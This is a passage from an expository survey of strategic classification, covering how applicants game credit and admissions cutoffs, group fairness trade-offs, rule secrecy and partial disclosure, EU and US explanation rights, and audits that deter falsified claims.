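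Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds generally when the decision maker must use one rule for everyone. However the decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake, the best rule never wrongly rejects anyone from the low-cost group and never wrongly accepts anyone from the high-cost group. The result covers rules based on a single score, with almost any increasing cost, and rules based on several features, with linear costs. It assumes that the decision maker knows the costs and that the true standard for the high-cost group is no higher than for the low-cost group.

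If the groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the lender in the example is indifferent between cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8. In practice, points may get harder to gain as scores rise. Neither group can then move far near a high cutoff, so the groups' effective cutoffs are closer together there. Hu and colleagues proved that, when scores are spread evenly and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the decision maker in this case chooses the cutoff that is right for the low-cost group. If points instead get easier to gain as scores rise, it chooses the cutoff that is right for the high-cost group.

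### Why a subsidy can leave everyone worse off

One remedy is to help the second group with its costs. Suppose that group is slightly larger than the first, so the lender uses a cutoff of 0.7. The lender then offers to pay half of the second group's costs. Everyone can now move 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.8 would avoid all mistakes. If avoiding them is worth more to the lender than the subsidy costs, it will raise the cutoff to 0.8.

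No applicant gains from this. Some unqualified people in the first group lose their loans, and many qualified people in both groups have to raise their scores further. An applicant from the second group with a true score of 0.65 used to pay 0.5 to reach the cutoff and now pays 0.75, even with the subsidy.

Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist with an example in which the subsidized group also loses places. Without a subsidy, the decision maker used a cutoff of about 0.40, which admitted the right people from the disadvantaged group but also some unqualified people from the other group. It then paid 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raised the cutoff to about 0.55. Its mistakes fell from about 6.4 to 2.4 per 100 applicants, but all the remaining mistakes were rejections of qualified people from the subsidized group.

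Subsidies don't always do harm. If the lender had used a cutoff of 0.8 all along, paying half of the second group's costs would lead it to accept the qualified people it had been rejecting and change nothing for the first group. The harm comes from the higher cutoff, so Hu and colleagues suggest that a decision maker who offers a subsidy should keep classifying people as it did before.

### Who bears the social burden?

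The social burden in the table also counts qualified people who would rather give up than pay. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* calls the difference between two groups' burdens the social gap. If one group's costs are *κ* times the other's and qualified people in both groups start with the same spread of scores, then

social gap = (*κ* − 1) × social burden of the low-cost group.

In the example, *κ* is 2, so the gap equals the first group's burden. The gap rises from 0.06 to 0.25 when the cutoff goes from 0.7 to 0.8.

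A gap can also arise when raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. Suppose an employer counts the grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who aren't native speakers, so qualified non-native speakers look worse than they are. The paper proves that this gap also grows as the cutoff rises, for a broad range of assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score.

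A 2018 case study used 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a high cutoff left more of them needing to raise their scores. The study had no data on how hard it is to gain a point, so it tested a range of assumptions. Under every assumption, the difference in burden between the two groups grew as the cutoff rose, and it grew faster when points were harder to gain. The study therefore measured the difference in starting scores but not the size of the resulting burden.

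The paper recommends considering cutoffs between the one set without accounting for people's responses and the most accurate one. After a disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their records, but false claims use up money that others need. In the two-group example, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the second group's burden by three-quarters and ends the wrongful rejections, but it also leads to some bad loans to the first group.

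### Three ways to define a fair rule

Researchers often judge fairness between groups by comparing rates. Selection-rate parity means the rule accepts the same share of each group. Equal error rates mean it accepts the same share of qualified people in each group and the same share of unqualified people in each group. Predictive parity means the same share of accepted people in each group are qualified.

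With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender accepts 40% of the first group and 30% of the second, which violates selection-rate parity. It also violates equal error rates, because it accepts every qualified person in the first group but only three-quarters of those in the second. Predictive parity holds, since everyone who gets a loan is qualified. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender violates all three. Yet the groups are equally qualified, and if nobody responded, a cutoff of 0.6 would satisfy all three.

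### When the fair rule becomes the less fair one

A decision maker might try to prevent such gaps by adding a fairness requirement when it trains the rule on old data. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) found, in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, that the resulting rule can be less fair than one trained without the requirement once people respond. They call this fairness reversal, and it can happen even if responding is equally hard for everyone.

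Suppose high scores are common in group A and rare in group B. The share of group A that scores above a cutoff *t* is 1 − *t*², and the share of group B is (1 − *t*)². A lender's ordinary rule has a cutoff of 0.5. To narrow the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, the lender can raise the cutoff to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3. Everyone can then raise their score by up to 0.2.

| Rule | Announced cutoff | Accepted before responses (A, B) | Gap in points | Accepted after responses (A, B) | Gap in points |
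|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 75%, 25% | 50 | 91%, 49% | 42 |
| Fairer, by accepting fewer | 0.7 | 51%, 9% | 42 | 75%, 25% | 50 |
| Fairer, by accepting more | 0.3 | 91%, 49% | 42 | 99%, 81% | 18 |

The gap is widest at a cutoff of 0.5. When people respond, the effective cutoff falls, which moves the ordinary rule away from 0.5 and the stricter rule onto it. The stricter rule had narrowed the gap by turning away people from group A who were just above the old cutoff, and these people can easily get back in. If the lender wants to use a strict cutoff to bring the gap to 42 points after people respond, it has to announce a cutoff of 0.9.

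Estornell and colleagues proved that if the fair rule accepts only some of the people the ordinary rule accepts, and nobody else, a reversal occurs at some level of ability to respond. The result holds for selection-rate parity and for each of the two error rates, under two broad types of cost function. The theorem doesn't show that real applicants have the required ability. The fair rule stays fairer if nobody can respond, and both rules accept everyone if everyone can reach any score.

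They also simulated responses to rules trained on five standard datasets, which cover income, local crime, bar exam results, school math grades and credit. Reversals were common but did not always occur. The table shows three of the rules before anyone responded.

| Data | Groups | Ordinary rule accepts | Fair rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men, women | 63%, 45% | 42%, 39% |
| Local crime | White, non-white | 84%, 26% | 62%, 23% |
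| Bar exam | White, non-white | 64%, 35% | 62%, 51% |

The first two fair rules narrowed the gap mainly by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, which is the pattern that leads to reversals. The bar exam rule narrowed it mostly by accepting more non-white students, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary rule across a wide range of responses.

A strong fairness requirement is less likely to cause a reversal than a moderate one. For selection-rate parity, Estornell and colleagues proved that the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one only if the weight on fairness is below a certain limit. They also showed that in some populations the fair rule is never stricter. Many institutions would probably choose a moderate weight, because they also want an accurate rule.

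In the study, the stricter fair rule can also become more accurate than the ordinary one, because neither kind of rule anticipates responses. In the example above, a lender that wanted an effective cutoff of 0.5 would announce 0.7, so the "fair" rule is also a version of the ordinary rule adjusted for strategic responses. A decision maker that can predict responses should measure fairness on the predicted data, but Estornell and colleagues leave rules of that kind to future work.

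### Do fairness requirements encourage gaming?

Fairness requirements also affect how many people game the rule. In 2022, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, analyzed a model in which unqualified people can imitate qualified ones, for example by paying an impostor to sit an exam. The benefit of doing so is

chance that a qualified person passes − chance that an unqualified person passes.

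This benefit is small when the cutoff is so low that nearly everyone passes or so high that nearly everyone fails, and it peaks in between. A fairness requirement therefore encourages gaming in a group if it moves that group's cutoff toward the peak, and discourages gaming if it moves the cutoff far enough away.

Each group has its own cutoff in this model. Suppose most people in one group are qualified and face a low cutoff, while most people in the other are unqualified and face a high one. If the lender must accept equal shares of both, it may raise the low cutoff and lower the high one, which moves both toward the level where gaming peaks. But if the qualified group is large enough and nearly all of its members are qualified, the common acceptance rate has to stay close to what suits that group, and the smaller group's cutoff falls well past the peak. Zhang and colleagues proved that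 in this case gaming increases in the large group and decreases in the small one.

They also found conditions under which both groups game less. In simulations based on credit scores and assumed costs, a fairness requirement sometimes led both Black and Hispanic applicants to game more. So a regulator can't predict the effect of a fairness requirement on gaming without knowing the groups' sizes, their costs and how many of their members are qualified.

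Under the single cutoff that Hu and colleagues studied, people who find gaming easy get in more often. But a lender with a separate cutoff for each group can raise the cutoff for the group that games more, which hurts the members who don't game. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a lender that ignored gaming had a gap of 14 percentage points between the acceptance rates of white and Black applicants who would repay, in favor of white applicants. When the lender anticipated gaming, the gap was 36 points if gaming was equally easy for both groups and 56 points if it was easier for Black applicants. All three gaps are based on applicants' scores before any gaming.

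### Can two incompatible criteria hold together?

Equal error rates and predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group, generally conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified people. Suppose a rule accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If half of the first group is qualified, the rule accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people in every 100, so 80% of those it accepts are qualified. If a fifth of the second group is qualified, the rule accepts 16 of each in every 100, so only 50% of those it accepts are qualified. Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that no rule can avoid this conflict, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

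Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that the conflict can disappear if people's behavior depends on the rule. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as reporting income honestly. The decision maker sees only imperfect evidence of this and makes a favorable or unfavorable decision. Let *T* be the chance of a favorable decision for people who comply, and *F* the chance for people who don't. The stakes, *r*, are how much better off a favorable decision leaves someone than an unfavorable one. A person complies if

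cost of complying ≤ *r*(*T* − *F*).

The decision maker first makes *T* and *F* the same for both groups by deciding some cases at random. It then adjusts each group's stakes until the same share of each group complies, at which point both criteria hold.

Suppose *T* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.3. Let the costs of complying follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, around an average of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. (People with negative costs would comply anyway.)

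| Stakes (first group, second group) | Share who comply | Share of favorable decisions that go to people who complied |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 84%, 50% | 93%, 73% |
| 2, 4 | 84%, 84% | 93%, 93% |

When both groups face the same stakes, a favorable decision is weaker evidence of compliance in the second group than in the first. Doubling the second group's stakes removes this difference, but the same decision then has different consequences for the two groups.

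Penn and Patty prove that their method can always satisfy both criteria without discouraging anyone from complying. They also work out when equal stakes would be enough. Equal stakes cannot work if, at every level of cost, a smaller share of the second group than of the first can comply at that cost or less. But suppose the first group's costs vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. Then 84% of each group can comply at a cost of 2 or less, so equal stakes that make complying worthwhile up to that cost raise compliance to 84% in both groups. Without stakes, compliance would be 50% in the first group and 16% in the second.

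Equal stakes can also achieve parity by lowering compliance in both groups. In another of the paper's examples, the groups comply at the same rate only if the decision maker penalizes compliance. Compliance then falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

All of this depends on people responding by becoming more qualified. If they only change their records, the share of qualified people in each group stays the same, and so does the conflict. The method also can't help with decisions based on things people can no longer change, such as a past conviction.

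### Are unequal stakes an acceptable price?

Penn and Patty don't recommend unequal stakes for any particular case, but they point out that institutions already use them. Means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income attach different consequences to the same decision. But those policies depend on a person's own income, whereas stakes based on group membership would give a rich member of the high-cost group larger stakes than a poor member of the other group.

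It also matters whether the decision maker raises the stakes with a larger reward or a larger penalty. In the model, doubling either one has the same effect on behavior. But a larger reward leaves nobody in the second group worse off, whereas a larger penalty makes all of them worse off or at least exposes them to more risk. When *T* is 0.8, one in five people who comply still gets an unfavorable decision. Doubling the penalty would make people in the second group suffer twice as much for the decision maker's mistake because compliance is harder for them, which is very hard to justify.

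Larger rewards are easier to defend if the decision maker bases them on people's actual costs, such as travel or childcare, and can afford to pay them. Even then, it needs a reason to insist on both criteria. If it keeps equal error rates and equal stakes but gives up predictive parity, a favorable decision will be weaker evidence that a member of the second group is qualified. This may matter a great deal for a professional license, which the holder shows to employers, and very little for a tax agency's private decision not to audit someone.

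The first step also has a drawback, since equalizing error rates may require the decision maker to ignore some of the evidence about the group it can judge more accurately. Under the rule Penn and Patty construct for their proof, half of the people who don't comply get a favorable decision. They chose that rule to keep the proof simple, so a better one may exist.

### Similar people on either side of a cutoff

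Group rates don't show how a rule treats two similar people. Under a cutoff of 0.8, an applicant from the lender's first group with a true score of 0.60 can just reach the cutoff, and one with 0.59 can't. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study rules that limit such differences in treatment. Under their standard of individual fairness, two people's chances of acceptance can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their features. They prove that no fixed cutoff that rejects anyone can meet this standard when the score responds strongly enough to the features.

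A random cutoff can give similar applicants similar chances of a loan, even after they respond. Suppose the lender draws a separate cutoff for each applicant, anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 with equal probability, and tells them what it is before they respond. Someone who starts at 0.60 then has a 50% chance of a loan, and someone who starts at 0.59 has a 45% chance. The expected cost of responding also changes gradually with the starting score. But the lender makes 5 mistakes per 100 applicants instead of none.

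Zuo and Khalili used linear programming to find the most accurate distribution of cutoffs that satisfies the standard. They tested this method on simulated applicants based on American credit scores and on 18,692 law student records. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines both kinds of mistake and equals 1 for a perfect rule. On the credit data, the largest gap between two people's chances of acceptance, per unit of difference between them, fell from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the law school data, the same measure fell from 3.2 to 0.6, but the F1 score fell further, from 0.68 to 0.59.

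Treating similar people more alike didn't consistently narrow the racial gap in acceptance rates. The gap stayed at about 35 percentage points on the credit data. On the law school data it rose from 44 to 48 points, though it fell to 35 with an even stricter limit on how differently similar people could be treated. Zuo and Khalili can add selection-rate parity, but this reduces accuracy further. A lottery over cutoffs, like Munro's coupon lottery, can give two people with identical records different results.

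### When groups know different amounts about the rule

Not knowing the rule can hurt a group as much as high costs do. Suppose the lender's second group has the same costs as the first, but half of its members don't know they could raise their scores. With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender again rejects 10 qualified people in every 100 applicants from that group. For this reason, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* treats a lack of information as a cost. Its example is high-achieving students from low-income families, many of whom don't apply to selective colleges even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

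*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies what happens when people see only a noisy version of a scoring formula. It first assumes that people take this version at face value. The group that can change its features more easily still sees its scores rise more on average, however noisy the information is. But its members also respond more strongly to the errors, and waste more effort on features that hardly count. With enough noise, they end up worse off than the other group.

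A decision maker could therefore make the two groups' net gains equal by revealing the right amount about its formula, but this can take away most of what each group would gain under full disclosure. In the illustration by Avasarala and colleagues, full disclosure gives the low-cost group an average net gain of 0.375 and the high-cost group 0.167. The gains become equal when both have fallen to about 0.034.

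The results are less extreme if people realize that their information is unreliable and combine it with what they already believed. The gap between the groups then stays within limits, however noisy the information, although still often smallest when the decision maker reveals only part of the formula. Avasarala and colleagues also let the two groups start with different beliefs about the formula, and derive limits on the gap that depend on how much the groups' information overlaps.

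## Does it help to keep the rule secret, and does the law allow it?

Telling nobody about a rule is one way to stop some groups from knowing more about it than others. The usual argument for secrecy, though, is that people can't aim for a cutoff they don't know. Police forces, tax agencies and credit bureaus all make this argument. In an affidavit quoted in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019), the FBI warned that discussing its phone-tracking equipment in court could help suspects evade it. Some of the evidence supports secrecy. In Colombia, the bunching below the poverty cutoff began only after officials received the formula, and in Nairobi the secret rules were more accurate than the disclosed ones.

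People who don't know a rule often act on a guess about it, rather than leaving their records alone as the argument for secrecy requires. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA asked people to donate their credit data so it could reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a large credit bureau.

### When applicants guess wrongly

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that expects gaming and also keeps its rule secret. It uses a strategy-robust rule, which it designed for applicants who know the rule. The applicants don't know it, so they infer an approximate version from the records and results of other people. The "price of opacity" is

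error when the rule is secret − error when it is public.

In the earlier lending example, people with true scores of 0.6 or above were qualified and nobody could profitably raise their score by more than 0.2, so the robust cutoff was 0.8. Suppose the lender keeps this cutoff secret and everyone believes it is 0.78. Applicants who start between 0.58 and 0.78 raise their scores to 0.78 and fail. Those who start between 0.78 and 0.8 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail.

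| Actual cutoff | Cutoff that applicants believe in | Mistakes per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 20 qualified rejected |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 2 qualified rejected |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 20 unqualified accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 18 unqualified accepted |

If nobody responds to the rule, cutoffs of 0.78 and 0.8 give different results for only 2 applicants in every 100. But if applicants believe the cutoff is 0.78 when it is 0.8, 20 people miss out on a loan because they stop just short of the real cutoff. Overestimating the cutoff does less harm, since only those who wrongly think it is out of reach miss out.

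Secrecy can also help. A lender that uses a cutoff of 0.6 makes no allowance for gaming. If applicants guess that the cutoff is slightly lower, the unqualified ones raise their scores too little to pass, while the qualified ones pass without doing anything. The price of opacity is then negative, as Ghalme and colleagues also found in some of their experiments.

They prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of applicants whose results it changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Everyone whose result changes would have got in under the public rule but fails under the secret one. Some of these rejections correct the public rule's mistakes, but they can't correct more mistakes than it made. If more than twice that many results change, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

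Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. They simulated the applicants' responses and used the site's risk scores, not actual repayment, to decide who was qualified. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The drop was still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096 results, far more than a real borrower could collect from friends.

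The site's records also show who knew whom, so the researchers could simulate what users would have learned from their contacts. In the simulation, one woman's original record qualified her for a loan. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and no longer qualified. Secrecy hurt people with few contacts most, because they had the least to learn from.

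These results apply to a lender that ignores applicants' mistakes about its rule. If the lender in the example knew that everyone believed the cutoff was 0.78, it could use that cutoff and misjudge only 2 in every 100 applicants. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a decision maker who can predict how people will misread a secret rule can still learn a good one. But hiding the rule usually makes people's responses harder to predict.

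### Telling applicants part of the truth

A decision maker can also reveal only part of a rule. An employer might tell candidates which topics will come up in an interview, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) ask how much to reveal when applicants already have beliefs about the rule. In their model, all applicants start with the same list of possible rules and agree on how likely each one is. The decision maker can truthfully tell them that some of these rules are not the real one, and applicants then adjust their probabilities and choose the response with the best expected result.

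One of their examples shows how this can work better than either secrecy or full disclosure. Half of the applicants have a score of 0 and are unqualified, and half have 0.4 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by *d* costs *d*. The real cutoff is 0.5, but applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

| What the decision maker reveals | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Mistakes per 100 applicants |
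|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 0.5 | Move to 0.5 and get in | Move to 0.5 and get in | 50 |
| Nothing | Move to 0.7 and get in | Move to 0.7 and get in | 50 |
| The cutoff isn't 0.7 | Move to 0.1 and fail | Move to 0.5 and get in | None |

If the decision maker reveals nothing about the cutoff, everyone aims for 0.7 to be safe. Once it tells applicants that the cutoff isn't 0.7, they think there is a two-thirds chance that it is 0.1 and a one-third chance that it is 0.5. An unqualified applicant expects to gain 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, by moving to 0.1, but only 0.5 by moving to 0.5. A qualified applicant is already past 0.1 and needs only 0.1 more to be sure of getting in, so she moves to 0.5.

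Everything the decision maker said was true, but the approach worked by leaving unqualified people with a false hope, which they spent resources pursuing. A private company might accept that, but a public agency would find it hard to justify.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any single-score cutoff at or above the true standard, full disclosure rejects the fewest qualified people. Complete secrecy never admits more unqualified people than full disclosure does. These results explain the lending example. No unqualified applicant can profitably reach a cutoff of 0.8, so secrecy can only shut out qualified people. When the cutoff is 0.6, many unqualified people can reach it, and secrecy may stop them.

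Finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard, even with a single score, when applicants' beliefs can take any form. Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for when applicants consider every rule on their list equally likely. In both cases, the decision maker has to know what applicants believe.

### Responding to last year's rule

Past rules are often public even when the current one isn't. Universities may publish the scores that earlier applicants needed, for example, and this year's applicants may assume that little has changed. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a decision maker that updates its rule as applicants arrive one by one. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The latest has a weight of 1, the one before it *γ*, the one before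 that *γ*², and so on, with *γ* between 0 and 1.

Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 2 when *γ* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. A college that corrects its rule after a mistake gets little immediate benefit, because applicants with long memories keep responding to the old one.

Secrecy can also multiply the college's mistakes by the number of different original records that applicants can turn into the same new record. Under a public rule, applicants who have no chance of getting in usually leave their records alone, so the college knows a rejected record is genuine. Under a secret rule, these applicants may change their records too, and the college can no longer tell what the originals were.

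Shao and colleagues prove these worst-case results for methods that don't use randomness. They also assume that one of the available rules would make no mistakes once people responded to it. If a college found this rule at the start and never changed it, the college would lose nothing by hiding it, since applicants could infer it from previous years.

The models reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about what applicants believe. In the model by Ghalme and colleagues, applicants make small errors that the lender doesn't anticipate, so secrecy tends to backfire. In the model by Cohen and colleagues, the decision maker knows exactly what applicants believe and can exploit it. In the model by Shao and colleagues, applicants' beliefs are out of date. Avasarala and colleagues also found that the gap between groups depends on whether people trust unreliable information.

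A decision maker that wants to use secrecy therefore needs to know what people will believe about the rule, and few have studied this. Some firms may be better off publishing their rules anyway. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm public.

### Is the threat of gaming overstated?

Cofone and Strandburg think that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the rule relies on features loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about, and if people can change those features and find it worthwhile to do so. People must also learn something new from the disclosure. They already know that lenders look at income, so a lender reveals little by saying so. When a rule combines many features in a complicated way, people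 may have to change several at once to get a different result.

Cofone and Strandburg also separate the parts of a rule that people can exploit from those they can't. Suppose a parole board wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but its software predicts who will be arrested again for any offense, because there is more data on rearrests. Prisoners can't improve their predictions just by learning this, but they and the public can object that some people are more likely to be arrested whatever they do. Cofone and Strandburg therefore say decision makers should generally disclose the outcome a rule predicts. They can often disclose the features and the data sources too, while keeping the weights secret, as banks and credit bureaus already do.

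In New York and Colombia, the people who recorded the data were often the ones who falsified it. Cofone and Strandburg are therefore too optimistic when they expect falsified data to be rare because the people being judged seldom record the data themselves. Hiding the weights also has the drawback, identified by Ghalme and colleagues, that applicants who know which features count may still guess wrongly how they count.

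Cofone and Strandburg are more persuasive when they argue that a decision maker with a poor rule can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide how poor it is. In one of their examples, a software company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. The company could keep this rule secret, but it would do better to use grades in software engineering courses and say so publicly. Applicants would then have a reason to study, and the company could check their grades with the university.

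*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) treats gaming as a contest in which each side responds to the other's moves. Its main example comes from American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on highways. Officers looked for a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can tell its drivers to clean the car and carry more keys, or it can send out decoys with messy cars and no drugs. The police can add more signs to the list, or set up patrols at bridges that couriers can't easily avoid.

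Each move changes who wins and loses. Large drug rings have the most to gain from learning the list and the most experience to learn from, so the police search more petty criminals and innocent drivers. Patrols at a bridge inconvenience everyone who lives near it. If a lender counters gaming by using features that are hard to change, such as neighborhood or occupation, it may treat people from poor areas worse. Frequent changes to the rule deter people who game it casually but reward those with the resources to keep working it out.

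Bambauer and Zarsky think that gaming usually makes decisions less accurate, but they also value the control it gives people over how others judge them. They don't rank accuracy, autonomy, fairness and efficiency, and mainly ask lawmakers to be open about which they favor. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and argues that gaming is a legitimate way to contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare. She presents this right as a speculative proposal, not as existing law.

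### What the law lets people ask

In the European Union, a lender can't leave an automated decision entirely unexplained. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in the SCHUFA case in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

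The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a firm could instead tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

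Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. A firm that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The authority or court may therefore let the firm keep some details from the customer. But a member state can't have a general rule that denies access whenever access would reveal a trade secret, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

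Bambauer and Zarsky observed in 2018 that European law often weighed transparency against trade secrets but rarely considered gaming. The 2025 procedure also concerns trade secrets, so a lender mainly worried about gaming may have to argue that disclosure threatens a trade secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including many used for credit and hiring. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one, but unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a human makes the final decision.

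Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed firms' duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it's uncertain how far people can use it before then.

American law gives people narrower rights but requires more specific notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, and the law makes no exception for complicated models. The official commentary on the Act's main regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. When a lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Bambauer and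 Zarsky say that Congress carefully framed the rights in that Act to limit gaming.

Neither law requires the lender to reveal its formula. Federal law also has no general requirement that employers or landlords disclose their criteria, although it forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race.

### When an explanation becomes an instruction

Rejected applicants will probably read the reasons for their rejection as advice. American notices can be poor advice, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. The official commentary allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people would correctly guess that a longer residence helps, but the Nairobi participants often guessed wrongly about phone use.

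Even a correct reason for a refusal can lead an applicant to waste money. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who is five points short. Paying off her credit card would add three points and closing a second account would add two, and each would cost her 0.4. If the lender tells her only that her card balance was the main reason, she may pay it off, reapply and be refused again, which leaves her 0.4 worse off than if she had heard nothing. If it tells her to do both, she spends 0.8 and gets the loan. If closing the account cost 0.7, the two steps together would cost 1.1, which is more than the loan is worth, and the best advice would be to do nothing.

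This is an argument for explanations that recommend a complete action. Cohen and colleagues point to a 2022 paper by Harris and co-authors in which the decision maker keeps its rule secret and recommends an action that each person has good reason to take. Because people can ignore a recommendation, hearing it won't make them worse off on average, as long as they correctly judge how reliable it is.

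To give good recommendations, the lender must keep its rule the same until the applicant reapplies, and it must know how hard each change would be for her. If it doesn't know that, it can offer several options and let her choose, as in the local disclosure method that Vo, Reddy and colleagues proposed. The lender also has to know which features are causal, or its advice may lead her to game the rule and even leave her with a debt she can't manage.

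The more exactly a lender explains its rejections, the harder it is to keep its rule secret. Suppose the lender uses a linear score with three features, and each rejection letter describes a changed record that would just have passed. Each letter then reveals one point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Three such points are generally enough to work out the whole boundary, so three applicants who compare their letters could reconstruct the rule. Vaguer letters would protect the secret for longer, but more of the people who followed them would change the wrong things.

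## Can checking applicants' claims deter gaming?

A lender whose rule has become public can still verify applicants' claims by asking for payslips, calling an employer or looking up a degree. Most papers about verification call each check an audit.

Without checks, a feature that is easy to fake can become useless. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings and would repay a loan, and the other half have none and wouldn't. The lender asks only whether they have savings. A loan is worth 1 to everyone, and giving a false answer takes effort equivalent to 0.2. If saying yes helps applicants get a loan, everyone says yes, so the lender has to lend to everybody or nobody. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, proved that if lying takes no effort and nobody checks, a fixed scoring rule makes honesty worthwhile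 only if it ignores everything people report about themselves.

When faking a feature takes some effort, the lender can give that feature less weight or raise the cutoff, as in the earlier examples, though either change hurts honest applicants. But the lender can't raise the cutoff for a yes-or-no answer.

### What makes faking unprofitable?

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let a lender choose how often to check each feature as well as how much weight to give it. In their example, the lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. One applicant is a point short of getting a loan that is worth 1 to her. She can gain the point honestly by earning the credential, which costs 0.6, or by raising her income, which costs 0.8. Faking a higher income costs 0.3 and faking assets costs 0.2. If the lender catches her faking, she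 loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2.

The full cost of a fake is the effort plus the chance of detection times 2.

| Way to gain the point | No checks | 5% detection | 20% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At 5% she fakes her assets, and at 40% she earns the credential. Checking deters a fake when

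chance of detection × loss when caught ≥ gain from faking.

Her gain from gaming is what she saves compared with her best honest alternative. For assets it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is just enough to deter her. If every honest route cost more than the loan is worth, her best alternative would be to give up, so the gain would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the lender would need a detection rate of 40%. Checking would then stop the gaming but wouldn't lead to any improvement.

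Whether people game a feature therefore depends partly on the institution that uses it. With the same rule and the same costs, a college that seldom checks claims could see gaming while a lender that often checks them sees honest effort. An observer who ignored the checks might wrongly conclude that borrowers find honest effort easier than students do.

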